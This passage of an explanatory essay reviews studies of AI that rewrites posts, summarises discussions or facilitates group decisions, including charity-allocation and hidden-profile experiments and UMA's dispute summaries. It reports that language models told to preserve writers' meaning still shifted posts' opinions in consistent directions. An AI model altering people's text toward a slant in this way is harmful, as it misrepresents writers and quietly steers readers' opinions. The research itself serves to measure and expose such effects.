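*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, presents a more realistic model that avoids this problem. The paper is about AI that rewrites or explains individual posts. LinkedIn, for example, offered to improve its users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing the feature in 2026.

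The team first measured the slant. They gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Models from different companies tended to shift texts in similar directions, including towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*).

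A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately (0.41) with its slant. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions when asked directly but made other people's posts less favourable. Asking a summariser for its opinion of the street closure would therefore be a poor way to check its summaries for slant.

For the spread of opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a standard model from sociology. In the notation used above, person i's opinion changes as follows:

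xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − wᵢ)xᵢ(0) + wᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and wᵢ is the total weight that person i gives to other people. The function f turns the opinion that j holds into the one that i sees. If nobody uses AI, f leaves opinions unchanged. The simplest alternative is:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The AI moves the opinion in each post part of the way towards ν, which the researchers call the neutral point, and leaves posts already at ν unchanged. The closer m is to zero, the stronger the pull. This has the same effect as adding an "invisible neighbor" to the network whose opinion influences everyone and never changes.

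Suppose everyone has the same w and the network is balanced, so that each person gives and receives the same total attention. Let B = (1 − m)(ν − x̄₀) be the average slant that the AI would add to people's initial opinions, whose average is x̄₀. Averaging the equation over everybody and solving it as before gives:

long-run shift = wB / (1 − mw)

When m is close to 1, this is nearly the same as wb/(1 − w). Otherwise it is smaller, because the pull weakens as opinion approaches ν. The difference matters mainly where the simple model predicts a large shift. If x̄₀ = 0.5, ν = 1 and m = 0.8, then B is 0.1, as in the earlier example. With w = 0.8, the long-run shift is 0.22, compared with 0.4 in the simple model. With w = 0.3, it is 0.039, compared with 0.043.

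The researchers also simulated the process on parts of the Twitter (about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections), Facebook and Google Plus networks. They estimated f from the edits that one model, Gemma 3 12B, made to real posts, and assumed that some users let it edit everything they wrote. On abortion, average opinion started out opposed but became more favourable as more people used the AI. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. In some simulations, the long-run shift was 8.9 times the AI's one-off slant.

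The figure of 8.9 deserves some suspicion. The formula for the simple case produces it only if people give about 90 per cent of the weight to others and 10 per cent to their own initial opinion. With 70 per cent on others, the average in the team's main example, the maximum is about 2.3. The simulations use more complicated versions of f and uneven networks, so the comparison is loose, but 8.9 clearly comes from the extreme end of the range. The connections between users were real, but the researchers drew the initial opinions and the weights at random from distributions they chose. They suggest measuring the effect directly in a large study of users on a real platform.

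### Instructions can add or remove a slant

The workshop abstract of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* calls such biases "easily controllable" through simple changes to a model's instructions. When the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the slant moved in the expected direction. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the models' tendency to make posts more favourable to abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

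They then examined a real product, the "Explain this post" button on X, which asks the model Grok for context. Using X's published instructions, they requested explanations of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, and another model classified the resulting 1,170 claims. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. Most claims about pro-life posts supported the post, and 4 per cent opposed it. After adjusting for repeated answers, the difference in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 9 to 38.

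This difference doesn't prove bias by itself, because the two sets of posts may have made different kinds of claims, some easier to support than others. In a more convincing test, the researchers removed each of X's four guidelines in turn and explained the same posts again. A guideline about challenging mainstream narratives accounted for 20 of the 24 points. Without it, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

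The rewriting models shifted posts despite their instructions, however, so being able to control a slant does not guarantee neutrality. It seems easy to push a slant in either direction and much harder to remove it, because someone first has to measure what a neutral version would be. A town clerk who wants the closure to pass has an easier job than one who tells the summariser to be fair, because the second clerk cannot see from the summary whether the instruction worked.

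### From rewritten posts to a shared summary

A discussion summary differs from a rewritten post in ways that change the model. On a social network, people read different posts, so a group of friends who mostly read each other can keep holding an unusual opinion. With a shared summary, everybody reads the same text, and each commenter's influence depends on how much weight the summariser gives them. Almaatouq and colleagues found that the centralisation of a network affects whether social influence does damage, and a single text that everybody reads is close to the most centralised form of influence.

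Random errors also matter more in a shared summary than in individually rewritten posts. If a model rewrites 10,000 posts and makes some too favourable and others too critical, most of the errors cancel out. But an error in a shared summary reaches every reader, who may repeat it in their comments before the next summary corrects it, so even a summariser that is unbiased on average could push a debate in one direction for a while.

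A summary that gives people unequal weight can shift opinion even if it is written faithfully, but the shift need not compound. Suppose supporters of the street closure score 1, people with mixed views 0.5 and opponents 0. The average across people is 0.62, but the average across comments is 0.675 because the two enthusiasts wrote so much. If everyone keeps the same share of the comments and gives the summary a weight of 0.3, the average across people rises by 0.3 × 0.057, or about 0.017. Later rounds add nothing because the summary's average stays at 0.675. A summariser that picks the most favourable comments in every round is worse because it adds a new slant each time, and these slants accumulate in the same way as b.

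Residents can also, in principle, check a summary by opening the thread and reading the comments, whereas readers of a rewritten post can't see the original draft. Checking should reduce w for those who do it. But a summary is more likely to remove a point altogether than a tool that edits one post at a time. Neither equation captures that loss, because both reduce a comment to a single number, and the ambulance remark would count as one more zero among ten.

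Opinion drifts more slowly when each summary covers more of the discussion. In the simple model, a summary describes only the latest round of comments. If it describes the whole thread instead, the older comments, including those written before any summary existed, slow the drift. Take ten rounds of equal size, the first without a summary, with w = 0.8 and b = 0.1. If each summary covers only the previous round, opinion in the tenth round will have shifted by 0.35. If each covers everything so far, the average of the whole thread will have shifted by only 0.13. Both would eventually reach 0.4, but most debates would end before the second did. TripAdvisor's summaries draw on recent reviews, which keeps them up to date when a hotel changes hands, but also means that reviews written before the summaries existed drop out sooner.

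## Summaries given to a group while it is deciding

In a live meeting, people may react to a summary within seconds and decide a minute later, so they have less time to correct a bad one than people in a comment thread that stays open for a week before a vote. According to Microsoft, the Facilitator assistant in Teams writes running notes that everyone in the meeting can see and edit, and it recaps decisions and open questions halfway through the meeting and again before the end.

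A model that facilitates a text discussion typically receives the transcript so far, including its own earlier messages, whenever somebody posts or a timer runs out. It may then recap who has proposed what, ask a quiet member for their view or suggest a next step.

No moment is ideal for a recap in a short discussion, because an early one covers only the first people to speak and a late one leaves no time to correct mistakes. The Teams notes appear a few minutes into a meeting. That delay hardly matters in an hour-long meeting, but a five-minute meeting would be nearly over by the time they appeared.

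### Dividing $7,200 among charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested whether an LLM facilitator changes what a group decides. They had 879 participants, in groups of three, divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. Each group played three rounds, with three different charities in each. In each round, members privately entered their own percentage split, chatted by text for five minutes, then privately entered a final split. Participants knew that groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the payout.

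Study 1 compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini in 68 groups. All three are small, fast models that newer ones have since overtaken. Their instructions contained little more than a request to help the group agree on an exact split.

Study 2 used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 225 groups. Each group completed three rounds in random order. In one, the model acted as a summarising facilitator, with instructions to recap viewpoints and point out common ground without proposing numbers. In another, it followed a set of principles and was supposed to step in only when it detected one of six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons. The remaining round had no facilitator.

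In one chat from Study 1, GPT-5 mini misstated a participant's preference just before the deadline. Three people were dividing money between a rainforest charity, a children's charity and aid for Sudan, and the model kept asking for exact numbers and averaging them. A participant called Swan typed "40-40-20" and then specified that the 20 was for the rainforest. The model's next message gave Swan's 40 to the rainforest and the 20 to Sudan, so it announced a combined split of 21/34/45 instead of 14/34/52. The chat closed four seconds later. Swan could still enter the intended numbers in private, but the other two had almost no time to notice the mistake.

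Long messages also take up discussion time. GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three participants together wrote about 100. At 240 words a minute, reading the model's messages would take almost half of the five minutes available. The summarising facilitator in Study 2 wrote less, but its 186 words still exceeded the participants' 128.

### Did the groups agree more?

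To measure consensus, Parisi and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average squared difference between two members' percentages for the same charity, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine percentages. The researchers then rescaled α to run from 0 to 100:

score = (300α + 100) / 4

With three people and three charities, this has a simpler meaning. Let W be the sum of squared deviations of the percentages from the average for their charity, and T the sum of squared deviations of all nine from their overall average. Then Dₒ = W/3 and Dₑ = T/4, so α = 1 − 4W/(3T), and:

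score = 100 × (1 − W/T)

The score is therefore the percentage of the variation in the nine numbers that comes from differences between charities rather than between people. In one discussion, the three members opened with splits of 50/25/25, 30/30/40 and 25/45/30 between oceans, orphans and rainforests, which score about 2. If all three had then entered the same uneven split, they would have scored 100.

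The measure gives odd results when people favour a nearly even split. If three members choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34, their choices differ by only one percentage point for any charity, yet they score 0 because each member gives the extra point to a different charity.

| Facilitator | Score before discussion | Score after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-5 mini | 50.2 | 67.5 | 17.3 |
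| Study 1: Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.9 | 71.8 | 27.9 |
| Study 1: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2 | 70.5 | 26.2 |
| Study 2: none | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 |
| Study 2: summarising | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 |
| Study 2: principles-guided | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 |

Neither facilitator in Study 2 changed the increase significantly. The increase was smaller with the principles-guided facilitator than with none, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive. The reported standard errors give the summarising facilitator's 2.9-point advantage a 95 per cent interval of roughly −3 to 9, so a modest benefit remains possible. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with a perfect score, which left little room for improvement. A measure based on the distance between members' splits gave similar results, so the odd behaviour of alpha probably doesn't explain the lack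 of effect.

### Which charity gained or lost

Agreement barely changed, but some allocations did. In Study 2, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-guided facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues report that in Study 1 the International Fund for Animal Welfare received more under Gemini than in an all-human baseline, but Study 1 had no unfacilitated groups, so this result is much weaker.

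The researchers suggest that facilitators steered groups by repeating participants' proposals. When a model restates an unusual split, the numbers become an anchor and may seem more legitimate. In one transcript, three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. Bear proposed 40/40/20 and Alligator 50/50/0, adding "I can definitely change". Gemini restated both splits, and nine seconds later Bear offered to accept 50/50/0. Gemini then called 50/50/0 Bear's suggestion, asked the others to confirm it and announced a unanimous decision with more than two minutes left.

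Gemini may have pushed the group towards giving the orphans nothing, but it twice asked whether anyone wanted to leave them something, and Bear may just have been responding to Alligator. Groups can also adopt one member's numbers on their own. In a transcript with no facilitator, Lion proposed 50/30/20 and the other two accepted it within half a minute.

Repetition also doesn't easily explain the results for the Global Fund for Women, because the larger shift came from the principles-guided facilitator, whose job was mainly to ask questions. And repeating unusual proposals should lower a charity's average only if most of them were unusually low.

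The steering analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not choose the sample size with it in mind. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons with the unfacilitated groups, so about one would look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The reported p-values for the Global Fund for Women are below 0.001, low enough to remain significant even after a strict correction for 18 tests.

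Those p-values may overstate the certainty, though. Each charity came up once per group, so only about 75 groups discussed the fund under each condition. If the test counted all 225 members separately, it treated people who had just agreed on a split as independent. If the members of each group agreed completely, counting groups instead would change a result at exactly p = 0.001 to about p = 0.06. Both shifts are also measured against the same 75 or so unfacilitated groups. If those groups happened to favor the fund unusually strongly, both facilitators would appear to have reduced support for it. Comparing each person's final split with their initial one would help by removing differences that existed before the discussion.

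The result is harder to apply to other groups because participants were rewarded for agreement. Those who wanted their group to count had a reason to accept any complete proposal, such as the one in a facilitator's recap. People arguing about their own street would probably resist more, but people in a routine meeting that everybody wants to finish might be just as accommodating.

If all groups had equal weight, the two shifts would have cost the fund only about $65 of the $6,281 that Study 2 distributed. A shift of 5.5 percentage points in a city's budget would matter far more, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether that would happen.

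### Feeling included and being heard

Participants often praised the facilitators for making the discussion inclusive. Inclusivity came up in 90 comments from people who liked the summarising facilitator best and 106 from those who preferred the principles-guided one, but in none from people who preferred no facilitator. Yet messages were no more evenly divided between members with a facilitator than without one. The variance in the number of messages within a group was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles-guided one, differences well within the margin of error.

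Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase overstates the effect, because participants' ratings of how far they felt heard and understood were no higher with a facilitator. The ratings, collected after each round, averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. The comments about inclusivity came from people explaining why they liked a particular facilitator, who tend to mention its good points. The paper's abstract also reports greater trust in the process, but the survey had no question about trust.

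Even the general preference for facilitation is less clear than it looks, because participants chose their favourite of three rounds and two of those had a facilitator. Random choices would favour facilitation two to one. Of those who preferred no facilitator, 239 cited the group's high level of agreement. If these were 239 different people, at least 35 per cent of participants preferred the unfacilitated round, slightly more than the third expected by chance.

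Counting messages is also a poor way to find out who was heard, because someone can write five messages that the others ignore, or one that determines the decision. A better measure would compare each member's initial split with the group's final one, to see whose preferences the decision reflected. This matters especially for summaries, because a summary can name all three members and still leave two of them without influence.

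### Hidden-profile tasks

There is no correct way to divide money among charities, so the experiment can't show whether facilitation improves decisions. Researchers can test that with hidden-profile tasks, which require members to combine facts that they hold separately.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated on ten attributes, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members knew the ratings on four attributes, and each also knew the ratings on two more that the others couldn't see. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person could see.

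| Information | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Public and participant 1's | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Public and participant 2's | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Public and participant 3's | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, and A wins only when they pool what they know. Groups often fail to do this because they spend much of their time on facts that everyone already has. A running summary could help by placing scattered facts side by side, or it could make the problem worse by covering only the public facts, which here would put C ahead.

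### More facts but no better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026; preprint 2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues gave a harder version of the task to 281 groups of five people. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Together, the 30 facts favoured Eldoron, but the researchers had distributed them so that Myloria looked best to every member at the start.

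Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had a facilitator, either a human volunteer or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had the same instructions to get everyone to share what they knew and to act as a "scoreboard" of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

| Facilitation | Groups in which everyone added a new fact | Groups that chose Eldoron |
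|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, but their decisions were no better. The differences in the last column are not significant, and the interval for GPT-4o compared with no help runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

Missing facts were only part of the problem. If the GPT-4o groups had added up the positive and negative facts that came out in discussion, 63 per cent would have chosen Eldoron, but only 23 per cent did. Facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron, perhaps because everybody had arrived preferring Myloria, a preference that a scoreboard evidently didn't overcome.

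The survey results reverse the pattern in the charity experiment. More of the groups with help heard something new from every member, but their participants felt no more able to contribute or influence the decision than those without help. Some said that the model rushed them or singled them out. Its messages averaged 79 words, while the human facilitators' messages averaged nine.

### Better decisions with an adaptive facilitator

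Córdova and colleagues had more success with the task about job candidates. They divided 138 groups (414 participants) equally between no facilitation, a facilitator that posted to the whole group, and one that messaged each member privately. The facilitator used GPT-5 and could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by arguing for a rival to the group's favourite.

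The system checked for new messages every ten seconds. One model scored each of the three interventions for usefulness from 0 to 100, and if the highest score exceeded 70, a second model wrote the message. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the draft and started again. This should keep recaps from being out of date when they arrive, which matters because the median discussion lasted under eight minutes.

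| Facilitation | Private facts shared about the best candidate | Groups unanimously choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private messages | 1.9 | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Messages to the group | 2.3 | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

Both kinds of facilitation significantly increased correct decisions, but only messages to the whole group significantly increased the number of private facts shared. Part of the improvement in decisions may come from greater agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose A, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, whether or not they chose A. If a facilitator persuades the third member to join two who already favour A, the success rate rises even though the majority's choice stays the same.

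The results of the two experiments differ by more than chance would easily explain, and their tasks also differed. One member of each hiring group initially favoured the right candidate, while everyone in the city experiment initially favoured the wrong city. The hiring groups also knew to identify the best candidate by counting exceptional ratings, and only their facilitator had instructions to challenge an early favourite.

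### Summaries or prompts to speak?

Neither experiment tested summaries on their own. In the city experiment, prompting individual members seems more likely than the summaries to explain why groups shared more facts. GPT-4o addressed a member directly in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators, and the main improvement was that fewer members contributed nothing.

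In the hiring experiment, nearly everyone saw a summary, so there is almost no comparison group. Nudges reached 59 per cent of participants when the facilitator posted to the group but only 22 per cent when it messaged people privately. Both versions led to the same number of correct decisions. This suggests that nudges were not essential, although the versions also differed in who could read the messages. The gain could have come from the devil's advocate as easily as from the summaries.

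A supplementary table from Córdova and colleagues sorts groups by how many members had enough information by the end to identify A, and shows how often each kind of group succeeded. If the groups with a public facilitator had shared as much as they did but succeeded only as often as unfacilitated groups with the same information, their success rate would have been about 36 per cent, little better than the 33 per cent without facilitation. Their actual rate was 57 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to come from what groups did with the facts rather than from sharing more of them. This estimate is rough, because some categories contain as few as three groups.

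Summaries could plausibly have this effect, since people can't weigh facts they have forgotten. But these summaries were unusually well suited to the task. The instructions asked for a count and a list of each candidate's exceptional ratings, which is almost exactly the calculation that identifies the winner. A summary of the street debate can't identify the best option that way, because nobody has agreed how to weigh parking spaces against ambulance delays.

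The public facilitator had another advantage. It didn't know the candidates' ratings, but its instructions listed which attributes each member knew about, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. A town's facilitator wouldn't know which resident to ask about the ambulances.

An experiment could separate these effects by randomly giving groups summaries, nudges, both or neither. It would also need some tasks in which the early facts point the wrong way, because a running summary could do the most harm there.

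### Private nudges and help before the discussion

A facilitator can also encourage people to speak without posting recaps to the group. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which sends private nudges to quiet participants in video discussions of about 8 to 15 people. A nudge can suggest one of the arguments the group has discussed least. Summaries tend to do the opposite, because they repeat what people have already said and often leave out minority opinions. But a nudge can presumably suggest only arguments that somebody has already listed, so it might not bring up the ambulances either.

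Gelauff and colleagues report that a randomised study in Finland found similar shifts in opinion on the platform, in video calls with a human moderator and in person. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants have also rated the platform's discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures. Given the charity results, those ratings are weak evidence of whether anyone had more influence.

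A model can also help people before the discussion starts, when its messages don't compete with theirs. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 391 groups of three to different activities before a policy discussion. Some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

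The chatbot groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups' and 0.27 higher than the written-reflection groups' on a measure of how well people justified their arguments and how respectfully they treated others. But the same model, Gemma 4, acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to people who had picked up its way of arguing. People who used the chatbot tended to change their minds before the group met, while the others tended to do so after talking to each other. Preparing people this way leaves the whole discussion to them, but a chatbot that asks people about their own knowledge can't tell them what only another participant knows.

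## Summaries read by the people who decide

The members of those groups talked to each other before deciding, but many decision-makers take no part in the discussion they judge. A token holder settling a bet or an official drafting a regulation often arrives after others have argued at length, and may read a summary instead of the arguments.

### How UMA settles a disputed bet

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on events by buying shares that pay out if they are right. After the event, somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond. As Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, the bond is typically $750, and anyone who thinks the proposal is wrong can challenge it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands. If the challenges continue, UMA's token holders vote on the outcome, and their vote determines which bets pay out.

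Many disputes are simple. Of the 3,323 past votes that Liu and colleagues classified, 54 per cent ended with the answer "too early", because somebody had proposed an outcome prematurely. Other disputes depend on how a few words are read. In June 2026, voters decided whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy had sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Some traders argued that the date of the sale decided the question, but Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count. Traders later sued over the resulting "No", according to a report that Liu and colleagues cite.

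After a challenge, a thread opens on the chat platform Discord, where anyone can argue for an outcome. Polymarket Guide's *The Discussion Phase* advises people to add new points rather than repeat old ones, and to make them before the voters' deadline. To vote, token holders must stake their tokens (lock them up as a deposit). The more they stake, the more their vote counts.

According to UMA's *Voting*, token holders submit encrypted votes in the first 24 hours of a vote and reveal them in the next 24. UMA's *DVM 2.0* adds that if fewer than 65 per cent of all staked tokens back the same answer, the question moves to another round. By then the first round's votes are public, so voters can see which side was ahead.

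Anyone who votes against the final outcome, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1 per cent of their stake to those who voted for it. The penalty does not depend on an outside check of the facts. UMA (2024) tells voters that the correct vote is whatever the consensus chose.

### The "Discussion Summary" tab

UMA's voting app has a "Discussion Summary" tab with a language model's summary of the Discord comments. UMA says the summary removes duplicate arguments but doesn't check facts, add arguments or recommend a vote. Another tab shows the raw comments, and UMA tells voters to verify every argument for themselves.

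Few voters have time to do that. Polymarket Guide's *Solo Voting vs. Voting Pools* gives the usual workload as four or more disputes per voting cycle, sometimes more than ten, with a cycle nearly every day. A staker who missed four votes a day for a year would lose about three quarters of their stake, before counting the rewards that all stakers receive.

Careful reading is rarely worth the money either. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a dispute costs about $1 for five minutes' work or $4 for 20. Someone with $1,000 staked loses $1 for voting against the outcome. If spending 20 minutes on the thread reduced their risk of doing so by ten percentage points, it would save them about ten cents. They would need roughly $40,000 staked to recover the $4. On these figures, a small holder who cares only about money would do better to read the summary or guess how everyone else will vote.

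UMA's description of the tab gives no figures on how many voters open it, how accurate the summaries are or whether they change anyone's vote. UMA could test the effect on votes with little effort by hiding the tab in a random half of disputes and comparing the results. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that Polymarket had sent more than 1,150 markets to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, so a decent sample would not take long to collect.

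### What merging duplicates hides

Removing duplicates is a sensible response to spam. In DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* (2025), several people alleged that bettors post under multiple accounts to make an outcome look like the consensus. The bettors they named denied it. If one trader did post the same claim from 12 accounts, a summary that merges duplicates would reduce those posts to one line.

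The summary would do the same to 12 strangers who had each watched a press conference and independently reached the same conclusion, and so would discard the evidence their agreement provides. The raw comments may not help much, because 12 accounts run by one person can look much like 12 people. A count of supporters would therefore be easy to inflate, and it would also put pressure on voters to conform. Leaving out the count is probably better for UMA, though it might not be for a town whose residents comment under their own names.

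Merging repeated arguments also favors the side with more distinct ones. If 30 people make the same strong argument for "No" and two people make five weak arguments for "Yes", the summary may have one line for "No" and five for "Yes". A hurried voter could easily mistake the longer list for the stronger case.

Comments that look like duplicates can also differ in ways that matter. Suppose one person in the Strategy thread had cited the company's filing, and another had found a blockchain record of the sale from 29 May. A summariser might merge the two into "several users say the sale took place in May". But the filing appeared after the deadline, while the blockchain record would have been public before it, so under Polymarket's reading of the rules only the blockchain record could have supported a "Yes". The second comment is invented, since Polymarket said that no blockchain data had confirmed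 the sale in time, but real disputes often depend on distinctions this small.

### Voting for what others will vote for

UMA relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because it is obvious to everyone. Usually the obvious answer is the truth. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) argues that hiding votes prevents voters from coordinating. But voters can all read the same thread and summary before they vote, and either can make a false answer the obvious one.

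A small example shows why. Let q be the probability that "Yes" wins, L what a voter loses by voting against the outcome, and g what the voter gains by voting with it. For simplicity, g is the same whichever side wins. The expected payoffs are:

voting Yes: qg − (1 − q)L

voting No: (1 − q)g − qL

difference: (2q − 1)(g + L)

Voting "Yes" has the higher payoff whenever q is above one half. The truth isn't in the formula, so it affects the payoff only as far as it helps to predict the vote.

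A voter with 10,000 tokens staked, for example, loses ten of them for voting against the outcome. The winners share the penalties, so if a fifth of all staked tokens are on the losing side, this voter gains 10 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.5 tokens for voting with the outcome. The voter is sure that the right answer is "Yes" and initially gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning. After reading a summary that makes "No" look stronger, they lower that estimate to 40 per cent.

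| | Chance that "Yes" wins | Expected result of voting "Yes" | Expected result of voting "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the summary | 60% | −2.5 tokens | −5 tokens |
| After reading the summary | 40% | −5 tokens | −2.5 tokens |

Either vote loses money on average, but not voting would cost ten tokens. The voter still thinks the answer is "Yes" but now loses less on average by voting "No". A voter who has read the whole thread and knows the summary is unfair might switch too, because the other voters can see the same summary and may have read nothing else. The same summary sent privately to one voter would not have this effect.

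Several sources told DL News that the penalty makes people vote as they expect others to vote, and one token holder admitted in a chat that they had voted against their own view of a market. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, replied that the rules encourage people to vote for what they believe. Lambur could be right about most disputes. If voters expect each other to be honest, an honest vote is also the safest, and in a "too early" case the truth is usually clear. The incentive to guess how others will vote is a problem mainly in ambiguous disputes, where a summary is also most likely to change the result.

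DL News also found that the winning side had at least 95 per cent of the vote in 26 of the last 30 disputes. These large margins are weaker evidence than usual that a summary could not have changed the result, because near-unanimous votes can come from easy questions or from voters all trying to join the majority. In the second case, a different hint at the start might have produced 95 per cent for the other side.

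The summary is only one such hint, and perhaps not the strongest. UMA's *Voter Guide* suggests using the market odds as a check and doing extra research before voting against strong odds, although it tells people not to vote on the odds alone. During the Strategy dispute, a "No" share cost 89 cents. A voter who wanted to know what other people expected could learn more from that price than from a summary without counts.

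### Who holds the votes

A summary can change the result only if it influences people with enough votes, and at UMA a few large holders have most of them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of votes and the top 13 more than 65 per cent, enough to meet the threshold. If those 13 agreed, a summary that persuaded every other token holder would make no difference. The largest holders also have the most money at risk, and so the best reason to read the full thread. The tab therefore probably influences the smallest holders most.

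Some voters have also bet on the answer. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis of blockchain data, described by Chepkova, linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. That figure doesn't show how large the bets were or whether they changed any result, but a voter can stand to gain far more from a bet than they would lose by voting against the final result. The Defiant mentions a trader whose bet of $19,610 in the Strategy market would have paid about $200,000. If the same person had $1 million staked with UMA, voting against the final result would cost them $1,000.

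Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the tokens staked at the time. In 24 markets, the possible gain from a false result exceeded the value of the stake needed to control the vote. UMA has no independent check on a manipulated vote. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

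The best-known failure involved both votes and comments. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but UMA's voters settled on "Yes". According to DL News, people had allegedly flooded the Discord thread with posts urging voters to do so. A summary that merged duplicates would have made these posts look less numerous, but if it didn't check facts, it could still have repeated their central claim. The wording of a summary seems a smaller problem than concentrated votes and bets on the outcome.

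### Summaries of public consultations

Officials who run a public consultation rarely have a bet on the answer, but they may have far more to read. Reading ten thousand responses at three minutes each would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. If ten officials shared the work, each would read only a tenth of the responses, and someone would still have to summarise what they found.

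In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) accept that language models could help here, since people who read these responses by hand also lose information and have their own biases. Beth Simone Noveck goes further and argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that governments already collect input they cannot process, so residents' ideas "disappear into bureaucratic silence". Without a model's summary, most of the responses may go unread.

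Governments have started to build tools that summarize consultation responses. The UK's Consult, for example, sorts responses into themes so that officials can see what people raised and how often. Checking how often such a tool's labels match those of human analysts is a reasonable first test, especially if the evaluators also report how often two analysts match each other. But a tool can score well on this test and still fail in the way that matters most in a consultation.

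A formal consultation on the street closure might draw 2,000 responses, with each of five common themes appearing in 400 of them and ambulances mentioned in 20. A tool that labelled the five themes perfectly but missed every mention of ambulances would still find 2,000 of the analysts' 2,020 labels, or 99 per cent. Scoring each theme separately would expose the problem, because the tool would get 100 per cent on the five common themes and zero on ambulances.

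Lazar and Manuali make a similar complaint about the standard automatic measures of summary quality, which count the words that two texts share. These measures would rate "The closure will not delay ambulances" and "The closure will delay ambulances" as close matches, because they differ by only one word in six. Lazar and Manuali also cite a 2023 test in which models summarising public comments to an American government agency often made subtle but significant changes to the meaning. Current models may do much better, but neither word overlap nor a count of themes would reliably show whether they do.

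### The democratic objection and the reply from scale

Some of the objection would remain even if summaries became more accurate. Lazar and Manuali point out that summarising involves selecting and grouping opinions and, at the extreme, turns many inputs into a single output, as a voting rule does. An official who acts on a summary has let the model make part of the decision. The people who responded did not authorise this, and they may never learn which of their points the model left out.

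The objection matters most to the losing side. On this view, a vote is valuable partly because the losers can see how the result was reached and so have a reason to accept it. A resident who loses a ballot on the street closure can ask for a recount, but one who loses because a council relied on a summary has nothing comparable to ask for. If the summary was also inaccurate, the losing side has a reason to reject the decision. Lazar and Manuali add that the rare points a summary tends to drop may come from the few people whom a policy would seriously harm.

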